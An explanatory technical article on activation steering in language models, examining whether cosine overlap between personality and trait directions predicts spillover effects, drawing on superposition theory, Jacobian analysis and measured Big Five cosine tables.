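# Overlap between trait directions in language models as a predictor of edit spillover

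## Trait directions, spillover and what overlap is supposed to predict

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and much of what a user would call the model's character has a rough counterpart in them. Researchers can find a direction in the space of activations along which the model's answers become more outgoing, for example, or more anxious. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations strengthens the trait without retraining. This technique is called activation steering, or steering for short.

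Steering a model towards one trait usually changes others too. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered an open model towards nervousness, which raised its nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The rise in carelessness is an example of spillover, a change in a trait that the edit did not target. The directions for nervousness and carelessness point partly the same way, so pushing the model along one also pushes it along the other, which could explain the spillover. If this explanation holds in general, researchers could predict an edit's side effects by measuring the angles between trait directions beforehand.

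Overlap predicts spillover less well than one might expect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test so far, covered 67 behaviours and three models. It found that similarity between directions explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out of the fit. Understanding why overlap predicts some of the side effects, and why it might predict so little, requires knowing how steering works and exactly what the prediction is.

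### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer maintains a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that works on each token separately. Both parts take their input from the stream by a linear projection and add their output back into it. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Activation space is the space of vectors that the stream can hold at a given layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

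Layers communicate only through this sum, so whatever an early layer contributes to the output has to pass through it. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints of such deletion in a few neurons that seem to read a component of the stream and write back its negative. Both observations are relevant to steering, because a steering vector is also added to the stream.

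### Extracting a trait direction

Much of the work on personality in language models uses the Big Five, a model from psychology. Openness ranges from a taste for novelty and abstract ideas to a preference for routine and proven methods. Conscientiousness ranges from being organised and reliable to being spontaneous and caring little for detail. Extraversion ranges from seeking company, talk and stimulation to preferring solitude. Agreeableness ranges from empathy, trust and cooperation to competitiveness and self-interest. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and stress rather than calm.

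Feng and colleagues extracted a direction for each of the ten poles, using a procedure that Runjin Chen and colleagues had introduced in their 2025 work on persona vectors. A strong language model first writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. For the "consistent" pole of openness, one prompt tells the model to prioritise traditional and established methods, and its partner asks for innovative and novel ones. The questions leave room for either, for instance how best to organise a workflow for a team project. The target model answers half of them under both kinds of prompt, while the other half stay in reserve for validation. The experimenters record the residual stream during every answer, average it over the answers that show the trait, average it again over the answers that suppress it, and subtract:

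v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

This method is called difference of means. The subtraction should largely cancel what the two sets of answers share, such as topic and grammar, but it keeps every difference between them, which may include more than the trait. For example, an instruction to be traditional might also make answers shorter or flatter, and those differences would end up in the direction too. Filtering helps with a different problem, answers that ignore the prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which extracts a direction for altruism, keeps a pair only if a judge model scores the altruistic answer at 50 or more out of 100 and the other below 50.

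A variant of this method computes a single mean for each character and does the subtraction afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) sought directions for 275 characters, such as editor and ghost. They had each model answer 240 questions under five system prompts per character, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers in which a judge saw too little of the role, then averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the rest. They subtracted the mean over all roles before looking for the main directions of variation. The assistant axis is the mean for the model's default assistant minus the mean of the role vectors.

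Each layer yields its own direction, and some work better than others. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at five different depths. The average trait score was 50.5 at layer 5, 71.4 at layer 20 and 56.7 at layer 25.

### The steering rule and spillover

Given a direction v and an activation h, steering replaces h by

h' = h + αv

while the model generates text. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. With α at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the "outgoing" direction in Feng and colleagues' experiment gave extraversion scores of 23.2, 45.4, 85.0 and 97.7. A given α means little outside its own experiment, since activations differ in length between layers and between models. Many experimenters therefore scale v to length one and state the step relative to the length of the stream. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature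 Space in Large Language Models*, used a step one third as long as the activation they were changing.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, define spillover from trait A to trait B as B's score after someone has elicited A, minus B's score in the untouched model. The definition covers any kind of edit, so A may be elicited with a system prompt, a few worked examples or further training. They convert scores to log-odds before subtracting, because a move from 2 to 6 on a 100-point scale is a larger change in behaviour than a move from 50 to 54. Over 237 successful runs, untargeted traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the targeted trait.

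Steering strength can be varied, which allows a finer measure of spillover. Ong and colleagues steer each behaviour at five strengths, fit a straight line to the judged score of every other behaviour against strength, and take the slope. They arrange the slopes in a cross-effect matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j.

### Cosine similarity, in two dimensions

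The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Feng and colleagues measured 0.60 for nervousness and carelessness.

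Suppose activation space had only two dimensions, and trait A had the direction (1, 0). Steering the activation h = (1, 2) along A with α = 5 gives h' = (6, 2). The position of an activation along a direction of length one is its dot product with that direction, so we can easily calculate the effect on other traits.

| Trait direction | Cosine with A | Position before | Position after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
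| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | +5 |
| B = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.2 | +3 |
| C = (0, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| D = (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −3 |

Steering along A changes the activation along each direction by α times that direction's cosine with A. Steering along B with α = 5 adds (3, 4) to the activation and moves it by 3 along A, just as steering along A with the same α moves it by 3 along B. The same arithmetic holds in several thousand dimensions.

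Kozlowski and Boutyline make the corresponding claim about behaviour, that spillover is proportional to cosine similarity. Their directions are scales of meaning, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, rather than traits. They add the beautiful direction to the activations at the word "piano", ask whether the model associates pianos more with "soft" or "hard", and measure how far the probability of "soft" moves from its unsteered value. Across pairs drawn from 32 such scales, cosine similarity strongly predicted both the direction and the size of the shift. This is a favourable case because the behaviour is a choice between two words that immediately follows the edit.

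### The prediction in full

The table tracks the position of an activation at the layer of the edit. Behaviour comes out at the other end of the model, after further layers have worked on the altered stream. Let F(h) be the residual stream at some later layer, as a function of the activation h at the edited one. Let r_j be the readout direction of trait j, meaning that r_j · F(h) measures how much of trait j is present at that later point. For a small step along the direction v_i of trait i, calculus gives

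F(h + αv_i) ≈ F(h) + α J v_i

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of F's partial derivatives at h. It is the linear map that carries a small change at the edited layer to the later one. Taking the dot product with r_j on both sides and subtracting the unsteered value leaves

change in trait j ≈ α r_j · (J v_i)

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an equivalent expression for units finer than traits, but uses it only to motivate the choice of what to measure. Ong and colleagues turn it into a working forecast. They replace r_j with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the judged score of behaviour j in ordinary text. They replace J with a single matrix W, also fitted on unsteered text, which uses the stream at the point of injection to predict the stream four or five layers later. The forecast is the dot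 product of Wv_i and the probe's weights. W only approximates J, because the true J changes from one token to the next and W is a single fit to all of them.

The formula does not contain cosine similarity, but for directions of length one, its right-hand side reduces to α cos(v_i, v_j) if J leaves v_i unchanged and r_j equals v_j. The step must also be small enough, or the model close enough to linear, for the first-order approximation to hold. Each of these three assumptions can fail independently.

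### Later layers pass the change on unaltered

Because every layer only adds to the stream, J has the form I + K, where the identity matrix I passes the change through unaltered and K represents what later layers add in response. The formula therefore splits into α r_j · v_i and α r_j · (K v_i), and cosine similarity captures only the first term. The architecture gives us reason to expect overlap to matter, but no reason to expect K to be small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how one component passes information to another when the directions it writes to line up with the directions the other reads from. A steering vector that lies along such reading directions will cause later components to write to the stream as well, and what they write can point in any direction.

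Suppose the two-dimensional example also has a later layer that reads the first coordinate of the stream and adds −1.5 times that value to the second. Steering along A with α = 5 now produces a change of (5, −7.5). Along B, that change measures 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 7.5 = −3, whereas the cosine predicts +3. Steering along B with the same α produces (3, −0.5), which still raises A by 3, even though steering along A lowers B. As Ong and colleagues point out, no symmetric measure can predict both effects, because it must give the same value for each. Such asymmetry does occur in practice, and not only under steering. Hunter and colleagues found that training a model to be spiteful changes its style of reasoning far more than training on that style changes its spite.

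### The trait is read along the direction that induces it

One adds the vector v_j to increase trait j, and projects activations onto the vector r_j to measure it. The two are easy to confuse because a difference of means is often used for both. In the example, the steering directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.6, but if B's readout were (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), steering along A would not change B's reading, even with no later layer.

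In practice, too, a behaviour can have a probe that detects it but no known direction that reliably induces it. Ong and colleagues could fit a probe for all 67 of their behaviours, because a probe only has to recognise a behaviour in existing text. They had directions that reliably induced the behaviour for only 52 on each of two models and 47 on the third. Some of the probes were poor, so the shortfall does not measure the angle between the reading and inducing directions. But it left 15 or 20 behaviours per model with no validated v_j to compare with anything.

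### The response is linear

The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the step, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) spells out in its own first-order treatment of steering, and it is safe only while the step stays small. A third of the length of the activation is not obviously small. Feng and colleagues report a close to linear relation between α and questionnaire scores for most traits, with correlations above 0.9, but their trait scores from 0 to 100 look less tidy:

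| Trait | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Carelessness rises almost entirely in the first step, while nervousness rises more in the second. Dependability starts at the ceiling, so a forecast that it will increase would fail whatever the geometry. Self-interest hardly moves, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Keeping α in a moderate range helps. Ong and colleagues restrict each behaviour to strengths at which the text stays coherent, and find only minor departures from a straight line there. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the curvature that does occur mainly to the downstream Jacobian rather than to which behaviour is steered. If that is right, the first assumption and this one tend to fail in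 the same place.

Trait directions change with context, whereas in a truly linear model J would be the same for every text and the directions presumably would be too. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, extracted a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis from Llama 3.1 8B under different system prompts. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 with a prompt for a liberal Democrat, −0.47 with a prompt for a conservative Republican, and close to zero with no system prompt. Spillover shifted too, and pairs of axes that lay closer together under one persona tended to show more spillover under it (r = 0.69 across 1,056 ordered pairs). This supports overlap as a predictor, provided one measures it in the context where the edit will run.

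### The case for forecasting

Steering a model towards one trait can have side effects on behaviour that seems unrelated. When Feng and colleagues steered towards inventiveness, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 25.3% to 29.8%, an increase that a developer testing only for creativity would have missed.

Testing directly for spillover across many behaviours takes a lot of generated text. In Ong and colleagues' design, each steered behaviour requires 96 prompts, five strengths and four samples per strength, or 1,920 generations. The full matrix takes about 128,000 generations per model, and a judge then scores each one on all 67 behaviours. Testing another model or layer means repeating all of this. Their forecast, by contrast, needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered generations per model. Once the directions exist, computing the cosines between them requires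 no new text, and researchers already use the cosine with a model's refusal direction as a quick check on whether a steering vector is safe.

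## What superposition theory predicts about interference between traits

The cosine between two trait directions measures how much they overlap but doesn't identify the cause. The traits may share some properties, as nervous and careless answers might. Or the model may have more directions to store than its activation space can hold at right angles, so that unrelated ones end up slightly aligned. Superposition theory describes this second case and predicts how large the resulting overlaps should be, which we can compare with the overlaps that researchers measure between traits.

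### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The theory is about features, properties of the input such as "this text is in French". In a linear representation, each feature i has its own direction W_i, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. An m-dimensional space has room for only m perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to test whether a network could store more than m features anyway.

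Each network receives a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. If the directions have length one, the recovered value of feature i is

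x'_i = ReLU(x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. When feature j is active, feature i seems to be active too, in proportion to the overlap between their directions.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to represent five features in two dimensions. It stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when features were active most of the time, but stored all five when they were sparse. If the features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon, in which neighbours have a cosine of 0.31 and the remaining pairs −0.81. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions has no benefit, however sparse the features are.

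Sparsity matters because interference does harm only when another feature is active. Suppose a network stores two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. If both are active, they cancel and the network can't recover them. But if each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25%, whereas dropping one feature would cause an error on 5%. When just one is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative offset lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too.

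*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a drawback of superposition with colours. When red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red (a third red, with no green or blue) has the same position as a salmon (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). If at most two of the three primaries can be active at once, each point again corresponds to only one colour, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon or white.

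### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent, so Elhage and colleagues also tried sets of features that always switch on together, and sets in which only one can be active at a time. Features that occur together end up at right angles if there is room, and otherwise close together, so that their interference is positive. With still less room, two such features a and b merge into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network no longer represents the difference between them. Features that exclude one another tend to have negative overlap.

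Sparsity also affects overlap. In a toy model with six features in three correlated pairs, the directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side when the features were very sparse. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually merged. This may be the toy result most relevant to personality, because traits are much less sparse than a feature like "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Almost any paragraph is somewhat calm or anxious, and somewhat careful or careless. If the result applies to real networks, frequent and correlated traits should overlap heavily or merge, and editing one would then change the other. Elhage and colleagues are unsure how much of their geometry carries over to real networks.

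*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with correlations from real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. When a network had to compress each input to 200 numbers, it placed related words near one another, with verbs in one cluster and sports in another. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but adding weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, restored them.

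The interference in these networks is often useful. "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly independent direction, and the network recovers it very badly when it is the only word present. But in 81% of the held-out passages containing it, the network recovers it better with the surrounding words than without them, because the band members' surnames supply some of the missing signal. "December" contributes to "Christmas" in the same way. Packing features together can therefore produce overlaps that look meaningful if the features are correlated.

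### How much overlap packing forces

For unrelated features, geometry gives a definite answer. Take n directions of length one in d dimensions, with n larger than d. According to the Welch bound, the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring sign, is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this expression equals 0.0156. It is also a lower bound on the root mean square of all the cosines, so concentrating the overlap in a few pairs cannot bring the root mean square below it.

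Random directions overlap about as little as carefully arranged ones. Their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 0.0156 again. A careful arrangement avoids outliers, but even the outliers are modest. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and the largest cosine among them should be around 0.11.

There is some evidence that overlaps in real models are close to this floor. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output layers of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. An output layer has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, usually far more than the number of dimensions, d. The mean squared cosine between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, as expected if they are spread out about as well as possible. Tokens stand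 in for features here because nobody has a complete list of features. In the paper's toy networks, rare features had larger overlaps than frequent ones, so the floor is a better estimate for common properties than for rare ones.

Published cosines between trait directions run from about 0.3 to 0.75. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the cosine was 0.6, steering along trait A moved the activation by 3 along trait B. With a cosine of 0.016, it would have moved by 0.08.

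When unrelated features are packed together, the signs of their overlaps also follow no pattern. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the arrangements that reach the Welch bound exactly, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine. They proved that once there are more than d + 1 directions, at most one of them can have mainly positive or mainly negative overlaps with the rest. Steering along a typical direction in such an arrangement would raise about as many features as it lowers, each by a tiny amount. This fits the finding that random steering directions have only a tiny effect on behaviour, but not the marked rise in carelessness under steering towards nervousness.

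### Trait directions as sums of features

A trait direction is unlikely to be a single feature, because a difference of means compares whole answers. An anxious answer differs from a calm one in many ways, including its vocabulary, its hedging and its guesses about what might go wrong. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this kind of structure composition and distinguishes it from superposition. A compositional code represents a green square as "green" plus "square", so it overlaps with a green circle because both contain "green". If the features are perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine between the two shapes' representations is 0.5, however many spare dimensions the model has.

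Suppose that trait A is the sum of p such features, that trait B is the sum of q, and that s features appear in both. Then

cos(A, B) = s / √(pq)

If two traits have ten features each and share six of them, their directions have a cosine of 0.6, the value Feng and colleagues measured for nervousness and carelessness.

Packing noise between unrelated features doesn't build up when traits have many features. The pq cross-terms between a trait with p features and one with q each have a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign, so their sum has a typical size of √(pq)/√d. Dividing by the lengths of the two trait directions, √p and √q, gives 1/√d again. Overlaps with the same sign do build up, however. If two traits have ten features each and none in common, but every pair among the twenty features has a cosine of 0.05, the traits have a cosine of 5/14.5, or 0.34. The correlated packing that Prieto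 and colleagues describe could therefore produce overlaps at the lower end of the range measured for traits, even if no single pair of features overlaps by much.

Prieto and colleagues also found structure that comes from neither packing nor correlations in the data. They trained a network on the relative positions of American cities (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for example), and it learned each city's coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the coordinate directions in its embeddings, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. North and north-east have a cosine of 0.71 because they are 45 degrees apart in the same plane. Traits may overlap in a similar way. If a model places characters on a few underlying scales, traits defined by combinations of those scales will overlap, and steering one will move the others.

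Shared features make spillover more likely but don't guarantee it. Suppose trait A consists of features 1, 2 and 3, and trait B of features 1, 4 and 5, so that their cosine is 1/3. If a judge scores B entirely by feature 1 and A entirely by feature 2, then steering A raises the score for B, but steering B doesn't change the score for A. If the shared feature is instead something like shorter sentences, which both sets of extraction prompts happened to encourage, the cosine is still 1/3, but steering either trait may not change the other's score at all.

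### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The two simplest explanations make quite different predictions:

| Observation | Packing of unrelated features | Common ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions | About 0.016 | Anything up to 1 |
| Effect of quadrupling the dimensions | Cosine halves | Little change |
| Sign of the cosine | Positive and negative about equally often | Follows the meaning of the traits |
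| Same two traits in a separately trained model | Unrelated value | Similar value |

The size of the measured cosines is strong evidence against the packing of unrelated features. Correlated packing is harder to rule out because its overlaps also track similarity in meaning and should also recur across models. Elhage and colleagues considered comparing networks to detect arbitrary groupings, but found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features are grouped together, and models trained on similar text will learn from similar correlations.

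Varying the model's width is a better way to test whether overlap comes from a shortage of space. If it does, it should shrink in wider models, whereas overlap that comes from common ingredients or a few underlying scales should persist. Prieto and colleagues found that the directions for the months of the year formed a circle in small networks and became nearly perpendicular as the networks grew, while those for Roman numerals kept their structure for longer. The test would require holding the training data fixed while varying the width, and extracting the traits in the same way each time.

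The way spillover changes with steering strength could also help distinguish packing from common ingredients as its cause. In the toy model, a small negative offset removes weak interference before it reaches the output. If the offset is −0.1 and steering adds α times one feature's direction, a second feature with a cosine of 0.016 to that direction stays at zero until α exceeds 6.25, more than six times the largest feature value in the training data. With a cosine of 0.6, it begins to respond at α = 0.17. Spillover from packing should therefore appear only under strong steering, while spillover from common ingredients should begin almost immediately as strength increases. Real models have no single known offset, so this gives the expected shape of the curve but not a specific threshold.

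The most direct test is to split both trait directions into features, usually the latents of sparse autoencoders, and count the features they share. This test depends on having the right features, and whether researchers have them came into dispute in the autumn of 2026.

### The 2026 case against superposition

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from neurons. Here, a neuron is one unit in the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, and the usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons, so unrelated features have to share them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation, which he had helped establish, was mostly wrong.

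Cammarata first returned to InceptionV1, the image model in which the standard examples had been found. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In versions with less capacity, neurons covered coarser categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

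From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Seemingly arbitrary mixtures often develop by gradual extension. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

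Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already shown that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each pass raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. It also finds that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though some are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

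In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what individual MLP neurons contribute to a model's output. Each neuron writes a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, two inputs that otherwise look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

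Reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neurons could still be clean if Hilton is right, since one can know what each part does without knowing how the whole works.

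In a more specific reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. Each neuron could still have one job, but a great many of them contribute to any single prediction.

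### If neurons are clean, traits can still interfere

None of these measurements was made on trait directions, which belong to the residual stream and not to MLP neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as having more linearly represented features than dimensions, and one part of a network can meet that definition while another does not. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, arguing that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression more.

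Interference in the residual stream would remain even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all, and each neuron writes along its own fixed vector into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the typical overlap between these vectors is at least 0.0156, almost the same minimum as for a million features.

If superposition turned out to be rarer than researchers had thought, the prediction for traits would barely change. Packing unrelated features together accounts for perhaps 0.016 of a cosine of 0.6, so nearly all of the overlap would remain without it. The case that traits overlap because they share ingredients would get stronger, because Cammarata's account has related things sharing a neuron, rather than the arbitrary groupings of the older account.

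It would also become easier to check. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding, the attention outputs and each neuron's fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The difference of means is therefore a similar sum, with each neuron weighted by the difference between its average activation with the trait and without it. One could list the neurons that contribute most to the directions for nervousness and carelessness and see what the two directions have in common. Going by inneratom-ai's counts, the list might include hundreds of thousands of neurons, most with small weights, so its usefulness would depend largely on whether a few of them dominate.

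Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. They report that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steer a model about as well as trained methods do. A list of such neurons would explain why two directions overlap at the layer of the edit, but it would not predict what later layers add in response, because the edit also changes which neurons switch on in those layers.

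## Measured overlap among personality, persona and value directions

Measured cosines between trait directions range from almost zero to above 0.9. The range depends partly on the traits and partly on how researchers build the directions, so readers need to know the method to interpret a cosine.

### The Big Five

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) give a full table for the Big Five in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. They took their examples from BIG5-CHAT, a dataset of text that displays a high or low level of one trait. For each trait, they ran 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and rescaled both groups by the same mean and variance. They then subtracted the low average from the high average at each layer. The final direction is a sum over layers, weighted toward those that separate the two groups well.

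| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.000 | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | 1.000 | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | 1.000 | −0.479 |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 | 1.000 |

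The table's caption doesn't name a model, but the paper's main one is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the table uses that model, the cosine of 0.036 between extraversion and conscientiousness is only about twice the typical size for random directions. The other nine cosines are all at least 15 of the standard deviations expected for random directions away from zero. Extraversion and openness overlap most, and a step along either moves the activation about two thirds as far along the other.

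Neuroticism has a negative cosine with all four other traits, partly because of how it is named. Some versions of the Big Five instead score the opposite pole, emotional stability. With that label, all ten cosines would be positive and average 0.39. The reported cosines average 0.01 because the positive and negative values cancel, so an average of signed cosines can make heavily overlapping directions look perpendicular.

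The five directions also fit mostly into three dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of vectors varies most, and the first three axes accounted for 93 to 96% of the variation in each of four models. These figures are less striking than they sound, because three axes would account for 75% even if the five directions were perpendicular and equal in length. The analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, which leaves at most four axes for five vectors.

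Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found much less overlap among the same five traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then recorded the model's activations while it answered other questions in character, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicts each trait's score. The resulting directions were close to perpendicular. The model, the text and the fitting method all differ from those behind the table above, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they show that there is no single figure for how much the Big Five overlap.

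### Effective rank

A cosine table for five traits has ten distinct entries, and one for 21 traits has 210. Researchers often condense such a table into its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that the directions fill. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, use the formula

r = (tr G)² / tr(G²)

where G is the table of cosines and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For n directions, the numerator is n² and the denominator is the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The result is n if the directions are all perpendicular and 1 if they all lie on one line. Squaring removes the signs, so positive and negative cosines can't cancel.

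The squared entries in the Big Five table add up to 8.6. The table's effective rank is therefore 25/8.6, or about 2.9, which is 58% of the maximum of 5.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports far higher figures. It compared three trait lists across three model families. The Big Five and the Myers–Briggs scales, which sort people by preferences such as thinking or feeling, had effective ranks of 97 to 99% of the maximum. An ad hoc collection of traits reached 85%. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the list's design and much less on the model. This is plausible because psychologists developed the Big Five by looking for a few broad dimensions that capture most differences between people, whereas an improvised list can easily contain near-synonyms.

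Some of the distance between 58% and 97% may come from the formula, because "effective rank" has several definitions. Another common one starts from the eigenvalues of G, which measure how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each of n perpendicular axes. Dividing them by their sum gives shares p₁ to pₙ, and the effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A third version applies the same formula to the square roots of the eigenvalues, known as singular values. The choice makes a large difference:

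| Definition | The Big Five table above | Five directions, one pair at 0.682 and the rest perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| Squared cosines | 58% | 84% |
| Entropy of eigenvalues | 73% | 90% |
| Entropy of singular values | 92% | 97% |

The workshop paper's abstract gives effective rank as percentages but doesn't include a formula. If the percentages come from singular values, 97% is compatible with one pair of traits overlapping as much as extraversion and openness do. Even the strictest of the three definitions gives 97% for five directions in which only one pair overlaps, with a cosine of 0.28. Effective rank describes the whole set, so it can be high even when a few pairs overlap strongly, and overlap would predict the most spillover within those pairs.

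The number of traits also matters. If the typical cosine is 0.1, the first definition gives 96% for five traits but 83% for 21, because each trait has more others to overlap with. A gap like the one between 97% and 85% could therefore come partly from comparing more traits. The overlap seems to have mattered little, since the same paper reports that removing it hardly changed the models' behaviour.

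### "Approximately orthogonal" and "entangled"

Researchers describe similar overlaps in opposite terms. Feng and colleagues call their ten trait directions approximately orthogonal, although opposite poles of a trait have strongly negative cosines and some pairs from different traits, such as nervous and careless, have positive ones. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports substantial overlap among Big Five directions and calls the representations entangled.

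A cosine of 0.3 between two trait directions is small if the traits were expected to be the same thing under different names. The directions are 73 degrees apart, and only 9% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce, so it is large for traits expected to be unrelated, and a step along one direction still moves the activation 30% as far along the other.

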